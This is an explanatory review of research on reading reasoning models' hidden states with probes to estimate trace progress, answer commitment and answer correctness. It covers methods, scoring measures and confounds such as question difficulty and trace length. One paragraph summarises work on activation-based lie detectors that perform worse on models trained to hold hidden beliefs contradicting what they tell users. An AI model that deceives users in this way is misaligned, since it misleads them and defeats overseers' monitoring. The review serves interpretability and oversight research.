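# Hidden-state signals of reasoning progress and answer correctness in language models

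## What are these signals, and how are they read from a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 family are well-known examples with openly available weights. Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. The trace opens with a special start-of-thinking token and closes when the model produces an end-of-thinking token, after which the model writes its response to the user. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, measured average trace lengths for Qwen3-8B of 1,459 tokens on school arithmetic problems and 6,809 on graduate-level science questions.

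A reasoning trace often contains several attempts at the same problem. The model reaches an answer, writes "wait", checks its work, tries another method and sometimes changes its answer. Someone reading the trace may not be able to tell whether the latest answer is right or how much more text is coming. Small classifiers trained on numbers that the model computes but doesn't write out can estimate how far along the trace is, whether the current answer is right, and which answer the model will eventually give. Researchers are interested in these estimates because they might show when a model could stop early to save computation, and might reveal something that the trace leaves out.

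### Hidden states and layers

Most current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, typically a few thousand numbers long. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe each layer as adding two updates to the vector it receives:

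*new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update*

The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward update transforms each token's vector separately. Because of attention, the hidden state for the 500th token of a trace can carry information about the question and everything the model has written so far. The model turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

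The model computes these vectors anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation. But it requires access to the model's internals, so most published evidence comes from open-weight models.

### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that learns to predict some property from a trained model's hidden states. Belinkov (2021) gives the standard account in *Probing Classifiers*. To probe a reasoning model, researchers have it solve a set of problems and save its hidden states at chosen layers and positions. They label each saved vector, for example with "the answer here is right", and fit the probe to these pairs while keeping the reasoning model's weights frozen. They then score the probe on problems that were not used to fit it.

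All the tokens in a trace share one question, so a probe trained on some of them and tested on others could score well by recognising the question. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, sampled five responses to each problem and kept all five on the same side of the train-test split. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, also split their traces by problem.

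The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no question it then squeezes the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** the weights, *b* a constant and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define one direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a given state lies along it. A two-layer probe adds intermediate units between input and output, so it can also detect combinations that no single direction captures. An attention-pooling probe takes the hidden states of many tokens, combines them using a learned weighting, and classifies the result.

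A probe's accuracy can depend on which tokens it reads. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. A linear probe on single tokens reached 31.85% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing, while an attention-pooling probe reached 87.98%. They suggest that information about the answer is concentrated at particular tokens, so a probe may fail because it reads the wrong ones.

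A more powerful probe may compute the property itself, or memorise its training data, and so reveal little about the model. For this reason, *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses only linear probes. Belinkov describes another safeguard, which is to train the same probe on random labels and measure how much worse it does. Boppana and colleagues ran such a check and got 28.24%, close to chance. The check is weaker than it looks, because random labels give a probe nothing to learn that could carry over to new questions, so a chance score is expected in any case.

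### Forced answering

Several of the labels that probes learn from come from a procedure that involves no hidden states at all. In forced answering, researchers cut a trace at some point, close the thinking phase themselves and make the model answer at once. Dong and colleagues feed the model the question, the first *B* tokens of its trace, the end-of-thinking token and the words "Final answer:", then let it complete the line. They do this on a copy, so the original trace can continue undisturbed. (They call each such interruption a "probe", a different use of the word from the classifiers above.)

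In one of their recorded examples, they asked Qwen3-32B how old Allen will be in ten years if Darrell's and Allen's ages are now in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. Allen is 99 now, so the right answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens.

| Reasoning tokens before the cut | Share of the trace | Forced answer | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99 | no |
| 128 | 12% | 99 | no |
| 256 | 24% | 112 | no |
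| 384 | 36% | 119 | no |
| 512 | 48% | 109 | yes |
| 768 | 72% | 109 | yes |
| 1,024 | 97% | 109 | yes |

From 512 tokens on, the forced answer no longer changes. The point after which it stays the same is the answer commitment. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, define it formally. They force an answer after every sentence of the trace, which gives a sequence *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, and look for the last place where two neighbouring answers differ:

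*t*\* = max { *i* : *A*ᵢ ≠ *A*ᵢ₊₁ }

The model has committed from answer *t*\* + 1 onward. In the ages example, the last change falls between 384 and 512 tokens, and the cuts are too far apart to locate it more precisely. The definition does not depend on the right answer, so if every forced answer had been 99, the model would have been committed from the start even though 99 is wrong.

Stopping at 512 tokens would have saved about half of the reasoning without changing the answer. Stopping at 256 would have saved three quarters but returned 112, a wrong answer to a question that the model later gets right. Stopping as soon as two answers in a row agree can also fail. The first two forced answers are both 99, which is Allen's present age, so this rule would have returned 99. The point at which the model commits to its answer can only be identified from the complete trace, and a probe would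 have to detect it while the model is still reasoning.

Forced answering also disturbs what it measures. Boppana and colleagues point out that the model still runs a few steps of computation between the cut and the answer, so a forced answer may combine information the model had not yet put together. They also suspect that small models handle the abrupt end of thinking badly because they would not have reached that position by themselves.

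### Four things a probe can predict

What a probe measures depends on its labels. Four kinds of label are common in this literature, and speaking loosely of a model's "confidence" or its "knowing the answer" can hide the differences between them.

**Relative position in the trace.** Eisenstadt and colleagues label token *j* of an *N*-token trace with *j*/*N*, so the 250th token of a 1,000-token trace gets 0.25. They then fit a linear regression to predict this label from the token's hidden state, and call its weight vector the thinking progress vector. Labelling requires a finished trace but no answer key, because the last token gets the label 1 regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

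**Correctness of the current answer** is a label that applies where the trace contains an intermediate answer, meaning an answer to the whole problem given before the trace ends. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". A second language model extracted the answer from each piece and checked it against the correct answer. They paired each result with the hidden state at the end of the piece.

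Labels can be based on the final answer the model will give, right or wrong, so they don't require an answer key. For multiple-choice questions, as in the work of Boppana and colleagues, the label is the letter of that answer. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that also works for open-ended questions, labeling each token 0 until the final answer first appears in the trace and 1 from there on.

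**Whether the trace so far is enough to answer correctly.** In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) get this label by forced answering, which means they cut the trace, ask the model for the answer and compare it with the true one. In the ages example, the label switches from no to yes at the 512-token cut. The label can be yes before the model has written down any answer.

These labels can differ even in ordinary cases. Suppose a model picks a wrong option in its first paragraph, then generates 2,000 tokens supporting it. A good probe for the final answer will predict that option early and with high confidence, while a good correctness probe should give a low score throughout. A trace can also reach the right answer and then abandon it.

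Some labels are similar to the fourth but differ in ways that matter for stopping. Dong and colleagues train their stopping rule to predict whether it is safe to stop. They count a point as safe if the forced answer is right or if full reasoning would have ended wrong anyway, so every point is safe on a question the model never gets right. Subhnil and colleagues instead let the model continue from a given point several times and record the share of continuations that end correctly. After 256 tokens of the ages problem, the trace was not yet enough for a right answer, but continuing it could still lead to one.

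### Scoring a probe

Accuracy can overstate how well a correctness probe works. Zhang and colleagues found that strong models get most of their intermediate answers right, and if 90% are right, a probe that always outputs "right" is 90% accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

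Suppose a probe scores three right answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in five of them, all except the pair 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83, even though the highest score drops from 0.9 to 0.45. Calibration is whether the scores can be taken at face value, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Suppose a probe scores 60 answers at 0.9, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers at 0.3, of which 10 (25%) are right. The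 gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If 70% of all answers are right, a probe that outputs 0.7 every time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A rule that ends the trace once the score passes some threshold needs right answers to score higher than wrong ones. It also needs calibration if a score of 0.9 is to mean a 90% chance that the answer is right. Progress probes predict a position on a scale, so Eisenstadt and colleagues score theirs by mean squared error instead.

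### Decodable information and used information

A probe that succeeds on new problems shows that the hidden states contain information that predicts the property, but not that the model uses this information. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and nothing in the procedure checks whether the property affects the model's output. He cites an experiment in which a probe recovered a property that was useless for the task the model had learned.

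*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions, so a probe's success does not identify a single correct direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment that split the direction of a probe for true and false statements into separate features and switched off sets of them. Switching off features chosen partly by their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off the features that aligned best with the probe.

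Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter only has to detect a problem. The same reasoning applies to a stopping rule, which needs reliable predictions but no explanation of where they come from. Claiming that the model itself keeps track of its progress, or acts on a sense of being right, requires more evidence. Researchers usually test such claims by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the hidden states while the model is writing and checking whether the output changes as predicted. A clear change is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it doesn't show how, because the added vector may disturb several features at once.

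## Do hidden states show whether an intermediate answer is correct?

Researchers looked for signs of correctness inside language models before reasoning models existed. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The model tended to give "true" a higher probability when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and larger models were generally better at evaluating their own answers.

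Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. To get labels, they sampled 30 answers per question and counted the correct ones. After training on trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia but only 0.624 on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). Because they fine-tuned the entire model along with the predictor, the predictor was not a probe, and the fine-tuning may have created information that the model did not have before. They also warn that the predictor may have learned how hard questions are in general rather than which ones this particular model can answer.

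Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small network to classify each sentence as true or false from the hidden states that a language model computed while processing it, without changing the language model. They always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give about 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether a sentence was true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave 54%.

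The classifier did worse on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. Its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and it called about 70% of the sentences true when about half were. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71% at the best layer. The change of material affected the ranking of the scores less than their absolute values, and the same happens with reasoning models.

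Researchers dispute whether such classifiers detect truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they tell the user. Detectors based on activations had worked on prompted lies across 31 open-weight models, but they performed much worse on these 13.

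In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) studied chains of thought, the step-by-step solutions that ordinary models write when prompted to, rather than single statements. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems, chosen so that half of the solutions were right. Their classifier used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted with 60% to 76.4% accuracy whether the solution would be right. A text classifier that saw only the prompt was somewhat less accurate in all six combinations of model and dataset.

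Running the classifier later in the solution improved its accuracy in some cases. For Mistral on algebra questions, accuracy rose from 64.7% before the first token to 80.2% at the end, but for Llama on olympiad problems it fell slightly, from 76.4% to 75.9%. A prediction made before the first token cannot depend on a mistake in the working, so it may be an estimate of the question's difficulty. Afzal and colleagues also capped solutions at 512 tokens. Some solutions may have failed only because they reached the cap, which a classifier could partly predict from the question.

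### How Zhang and colleagues built their probe

Zhang and colleagues score each intermediate answer in a reasoning trace, rather than predicting the success of a whole solution as Afzal and colleagues do. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on its written reasoning) and QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning. The problems came from GSM8K, two sets of competition mathematics (MATH and the harder AIME), and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

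The researchers cut each trace into chunks at seven markers such as "wait", then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract and judge the answer in each chunk. They merged any chunk without an answer into the closest chunk that had one. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 MATH problems gave 6,259 chunks averaging 615 tokens, and 77% of them ended in a correct answer. On AIME, chunks averaged 1,652 tokens and 35% were correct.

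Each chunk is represented by one vector **e**, the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. The probe turns it into a probability *p* that the answer is right:

*p* = σ(ReLU(**e** **W**₁ + **b**₁) **W**₂ + *b*₂)

Here **W**₁, **W**₂, **b**₁ and *b*₂ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhang and colleagues tried 0, 16 and 32 intermediate units. With 0 units, the formula becomes a linear probe.

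Because right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, Zhang and colleagues add a weight to the training loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *w* α *y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ) ]

The label *y*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term penalises low scores for right answers, and the second penalises high scores for wrong ones. The weight *w* is the number of wrong answers in the training data divided by the number of right ones. In the MATH example it is about 0.23/0.77 = 0.30, which gives the right answers the same total weight as the wrong ones. The factor α adjusts this balance. Zhang and colleagues tried values between 0.3 and 3 and chose 2 for this model on MATH, so a right answer counted about 0.6 times as much as a wrong one.

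The weighting also shifts the scores. If answers with similar hidden states are right with frequency *q*, the loss is lowest when the probe outputs

*p* = *w*α*q* / (*w*α*q* + 1 − *q*)

With *w*α = 0.6, training with this loss should give answers that are right 80% of the time a score of about 0.71, so it does not guarantee calibration.

### How well the probe separates right from wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues trained one probe for each combination of model and dataset and tested it on new problems from the same dataset. They describe every AUROC as above 0.7, but one of their tables lists 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic. Probes generally did better on mathematics than on logic, and with larger models. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME, but that test contained only 104 answers to 25 problems.

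Their expected calibration errors were mostly small:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

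Of the 24 values, 21 are at or below 0.10. The exceptions are two AIME probes and the MATH probe for QwQ-32B.

A few probes score well on one measure but are still weak. On GSM8K, the QwQ-32B probe has a calibration error of only 0.03, but when its scores are turned into yes-or-no verdicts, it accepts 99% of the right answers and nearly all of the wrong ones. On AIME, the R1-Distill-Llama-8B probe is 85% accurate, but only 37% of the answers it accepts are right. Its accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 12% of the answers in that test were right, so rejecting every answer would have been about 88% accurate.

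Fifteen of the 24 selected probes were linear, which suggests that a single direction in the hidden states often carries much of the signal. However, the selection method favoured linear probes. Zhang and colleagues chose the setting with the fewest intermediate units from the ten with the highest validation accuracy, so they could select a linear probe even when another probe was more accurate.

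### Transfer to other problems

A probe for everyday use would have to work on problems unlike those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on one dataset and testing on another. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B they got these results, with AUROC first and calibration error second:

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
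| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probe trained on GSM8K works almost as well on MATH as the probe trained on MATH, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.84. On KnowLogic it reaches 0.56, not far above chance. But KnowLogic is hard for every probe in the table, including the one trained on it.

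The probe trained on KnowLogic ranks AIME answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME (AUROC 0.81 versus 0.80), but its calibration error is much higher (0.31 versus 0.10). This is probably because correct answers are much rarer on AIME. A probe trained on a dataset where 44% or 77% of answers are correct will tend to give scores that are too high on AIME, where only about 12% are. A stopping threshold chosen on the training dataset would then accept far more wrong answers on AIME. Rescaling the scores with some labelled AIME answers might fix this, but rescaling could not fix the GSM8K probe's poor ranking on KnowLogic, because it does not change the order of the scores.

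Results for the other models are harder to interpret because all five of their tables list the same three AUROCs (0.82, 0.84 and 0.67) for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on. This looks like a copying error and makes the listed gains and losses unreliable. The scores on other datasets do vary by model. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K, so transfer can fail within mathematics too.

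### Correctness before the answer appears

The probes described so far use the hidden state at the end of a chunk, where the answer is already written. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether earlier hidden states predict the answer's correctness. They labelled the state at the end of every paragraph by whether the chunk's answer would be right, then trained a probe on these states for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH.

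Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 74% at 95% of the way through, and it peaked at 79%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths of the chunk. Calibration error fell faster, reaching its minimum of 0.03 around 60% of the way through.

Halfway through a chunk, the probe is only about as accurate as calling every answer right would be. This baseline comes from the precision and recall of the ordinary MATH probe for this model, which imply that about 70% of test answers were right, though the share may differ somewhat here because long chunks contribute more paragraphs. AUROC also rises as the answer gets closer. This is better evidence than the accuracies that the hidden states gain information, because calling every answer right does not improve AUROC.

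Part of the early signal may also come from answers the model has already given. Traces for MATH problems had about six chunks on average, and many chunks re-check an earlier answer. If that answer was right, the re-check will probably end in a right answer too, so a probe reading the first paragraph after "wait" could score well just by detecting whether the earlier answer was correct. Testing the probe only on the first chunk of each trace would show whether it can predict an answer the model has not yet reached.

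### Scoring single steps

An intermediate answer can come hundreds of tokens after the mistake that made it wrong. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2025; presented at ACL 2026) estimates whether each reasoning step is correct. This is usually done with a process reward model, a separate language model that grades each step from its text. ReProbe instead uses the reasoning model's internal states. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with 1.5 to 8 billion for the reward models it was compared against.

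ReProbe is more elaborate than the probes of Zhang and colleagues. It takes the hidden states of every token in a step, from all layers, and compresses them into shorter vectors. A one-layer transformer then relates the tokens to each other, and a two-layer classifier scores the average of its outputs. Another version uses attention weights and next-token scores instead of hidden states. To train the probe, Ni and colleagues sampled three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning model itself labelled each step, given the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1's labels agreed with human labels on 95% of steps in one mathematics dataset and on about 90% elsewhere.

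Since wrong steps are rare in some datasets, Ni and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve. This is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of all steps that are wrong, which for Qwen3-8B averaged 0.278 over the eight test sets. The next table compares ReProbe's hidden-state version with the best reward model in each case. The probe was trained only on mathematics, so the planning and general questions test whether it also works on other subjects.

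| Model and mode | Test problems | ReProbe | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | mathematics | 0.498 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | planning and general questions | 0.667 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | mathematics | 0.403 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | planning and general questions | 0.474 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | mathematics | 0.631 | 0.748 |
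| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | planning and general questions | 0.558 | 0.532 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B writes a short solution with one step per line. On these solutions, the small probe nearly matches the best reward model in mathematics and clearly beats it on other tasks. Results are more mixed on real reasoning traces, where Ni and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. On Qwen3-32B, the probe scores well below the best reward model in mathematics, mostly because of GSM8K, where the probe scores 0.535 and the best reward model 0.930.

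The transfer to planning problems contrasts with the weak transfer between arithmetic and logic that Zhang and colleagues found. In *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university involved in the work, Artem Shelmanov of the ReProbe team explains the transfer to planning by saying that confidence is more or less universal across domains. The training data may also matter. Ni and colleagues trained two probes on equal numbers of questions, neither using hidden states. The probe trained on more varied questions averaged 0.507, compared with 0.461 for the one trained on similar questions. The two teams used different models, labels and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

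ReProbe's results also complicate the finding that a linear probe can easily read correctness. Replacing ReProbe with a linear probe that scores individual tokens lowered the average from 0.582 to 0.458. A transformer-based probe that scored tokens lost 0.060, so about half of the drop came from scoring tokens instead of whole steps. The remaining loss suggests that combining information across tokens helps for single steps, unlike for completed answers. Much of the information is near the end of a step. When Ni and colleagues replaced one token's features at a time with an average, the last token had the largest effect on the score in about 40% of steps. This fits Zhang and colleagues' decision to read the last token of each chunk.

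Better step scores modestly improved accuracy when Ni and colleagues used them to choose among several complete solutions. For Qwen3-8B with thinking off, a single solution was right 59.8% of the time on average. Using the hidden-state probe to pick the best of up to ten solutions raised this to 62.3%, compared with 61.5% for the best reward models. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on, the probe raised accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%. Choosing the solution to which the model had assigned the highest probability also gave 60.6%, and the best reward model reached 63.0%.

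### Does training on long reasoning strengthen the signal?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models acquire the correctness signal, or at least a stronger form of it, when they learn to write long reasoning traces. They compared probes on MATH for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family without that training. The instruct model's probe was much worse at separating right from wrong answers and was less well calibrated. This remained true when they scored the reasoning model's probe only on final answers, which are the only answers the instruct model gives.

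The comparison covers only one pair of models, and they differ in more than their training. The instruct model writes one short solution, while the reasoning model may have checked its answer several times, and a probe can pick up the results of those checks. The models also get different shares of the problems right. The instruct model's probe has at most 1,000 training examples, one per problem, while the reasoning model's has 6,259. The smaller training set alone could make the instruct model's probe weaker. A fairer test would run both models over the same text and train their probes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

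Other studies show that the signal exists without long-reasoning training. Afzal and colleagues found it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weak case here, though they measured accuracy and had 10,000 training examples per dataset. ReProbe works on Qwen3-8B with thinking off, but this is weaker evidence because the model had been trained to reason at length. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting whether a chain of thought is correct, and 0.79 from its first step alone. It also reports that hidden states predict correctness better than surface features of the text in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Long-reasoning training may still strengthen the signal, but Zhang and colleagues' comparison cannot show by how much.

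### Does the model use the signal?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use this information well. Their probes support the claim that the models encode correctness. The claim that the models fail to use it well depends on the information being in a form they could use, and experiments that change hidden states have so far given little support for this.

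In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, copying hidden states from correct solutions into wrong ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. The paper takes this as evidence that the signal is only a readout. But the transplant may have damaged the computation as a whole, in which case the result is weak evidence about the signal. Copying states does not always do such damage. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), earlier experiments of this kind recovered the correct answer from the hidden states of chains that had ended in a wrong one. However, those states may carry the answer itself rather than a signal of whether it is correct.

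*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) finds that a linear probe can detect correctness in traces where a model searches for a solution, whether the search succeeds or fails. Steering the model along the probe's directions did not consistently improve its reasoning, and neither did steering with vectors optimised to make correct final answers more likely.

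## Is the correctness signal more than length, difficulty and wording?

Models are wrong more often on hard questions and in long traces, and wrong traces sometimes contain more hesitant wording. A probe can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones by detecting difficulty, length or wording, without detecting whether a particular piece of reasoning is sound. High AUROCs like those of Zhang and colleagues do not rule this out.

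Solution length can predict correctness fairly well. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used three measures of length to predict whether a 2.6-billion-parameter model had solved GSM8K problems, and got an AUROC of 0.687. Part of this link came from Kirin's 224-token cap on solutions. In a rerun on other problems, 60.6% of answers counted as right under that cap. With a 448-token cap, 94.2% of the readable answers were right, so many solutions marked wrong under the shorter cap had run out of tokens.

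The evidence on wording is weaker. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong traces on H-ARC, a set of grid puzzles. Wrong traces had about 0.44 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters, after adjustment for trace length and puzzle. A second set of tasks showed no clear difference.

### Difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC

Suppose a model gets an easy question right in nine of ten attempts and a hard question right in one of ten. Without reading the attempts, we score every attempt at the easy question 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Pairing each right attempt with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. The right attempt scores higher in 81 of them and lower in one. In the other 18, both attempts are at the same question, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

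Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

*AUROC* = λ × *AUROC within questions* + (1 − λ) × *AUROC between questions*

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18, the AUROC within questions is 0.5, and the AUROC between questions is 81/82. If a dataset has only one attempt per question, λ is zero, so the overall AUROC cannot show whether a probe distinguishes right from wrong attempts at the same question.

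Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems. He scored each solution by the success rate of R1's other attempts at the same problem, and most problems had only one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.873, although the score used neither the question nor the trace. The same method gave 0.917 on 64 graduate-level science questions that Llama-3.3-70B had answered 256 times each. A probe has no access to other attempts, but it may be able to estimate difficulty from the question.

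### Four controls

Researchers use four main controls, and each leaves something open:

| Control | What it removes | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all traces for a problem on one side of the train-test split | recognition of problems from training | difficulty of new problems |
| Compare the probe with a classifier that reads only text | information that the classifier finds in the text | information in the text that a weak classifier misses |
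| Regress out surface variables | linear effects of the listed variables | other variables and nonlinear effects |
| Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | difficulty and everything else about the question | length and wording |

Researchers regress out trace length by fitting a regression that predicts the probe's score from length, subtracting the prediction, and testing what remains. This can reverse a conclusion. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how directly hidden states move from the start of a trace to its end. Before they corrected for length, harder problems gave less direct paths. But harder problems also give longer traces, and longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons. After they regressed out length, harder problems gave more direct paths in programming, mathematics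 and logic.

### Probes that read only the question

A probe can also use only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, as Afzal and colleagues' classifier did. Its score measures how well the model's internal state predicts correctness from the question alone.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes of this kind. On mathematics problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier using word frequencies and 0.61 for question length. But on coding problems, a word-frequency classifier did about as well as the probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

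On competition problems with known student results, the probes also predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human difficulty ratings did, so they measured more than how hard a problem is for people. When the model reasoned for longer, going from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, its success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so the information was still present.

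*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) trained linear probes to predict whether six models would answer trivia questions correctly, and compared the probes with classifiers that used a separate OpenAI model's embeddings of the question text. On new trivia questions, the best text classifier slightly outperformed the probes. On questions about cities and notable people, the probes beat the best alternative by 5 to 22 AUROC points, which suggests that they detect something about what each model knows. Neither method predicted success on GSM8K well.

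In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe on hidden states to predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct would solve each of 444 programming tasks at the first attempt. The probe's AUROC was 0.881 and fell to 0.842 after Di Cicco regressed prompt length out of the hidden states. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. Length therefore explains little of the result. Difficulty could explain much more, but the baseline did not include the tasks' difficulty levels. The study also used only one attempt per task.

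Hidden states can be barely better at predicting correctness than a baseline that accounts for the type of question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved accuracy by at most 3 percentage points over the best prompt-based classifier, a difference within the noise. Difficulty is also easier to predict from the question on some tasks than on others. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier given only the question reached an AUROC of 0.74 on a varied set of reasoning tasks but 0.53 on medical exam questions. Hidden states predicted correctness better after the answer than before it.

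### Comparing a probe with a text classifier

Subhnil and colleagues tested whether a probe on a trace's hidden states predicts correctness better than a classifier that reads the trace's text. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four per problem. About 80% of the 4B model's traces and 83% of the 8B model's ended in a correct answer.

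They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. Their probe, a small transformer, read hidden states from two layers at one token per step and predicted whether the final answer would be right. The text classifier combined many small decision trees and used eleven features of the trace. These included how often sentences check or abandon earlier work, where the final answer appears, and the number and length of sentences.

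| AUROC on new problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Decision trees on eleven text features | 0.78 | 0.77 |
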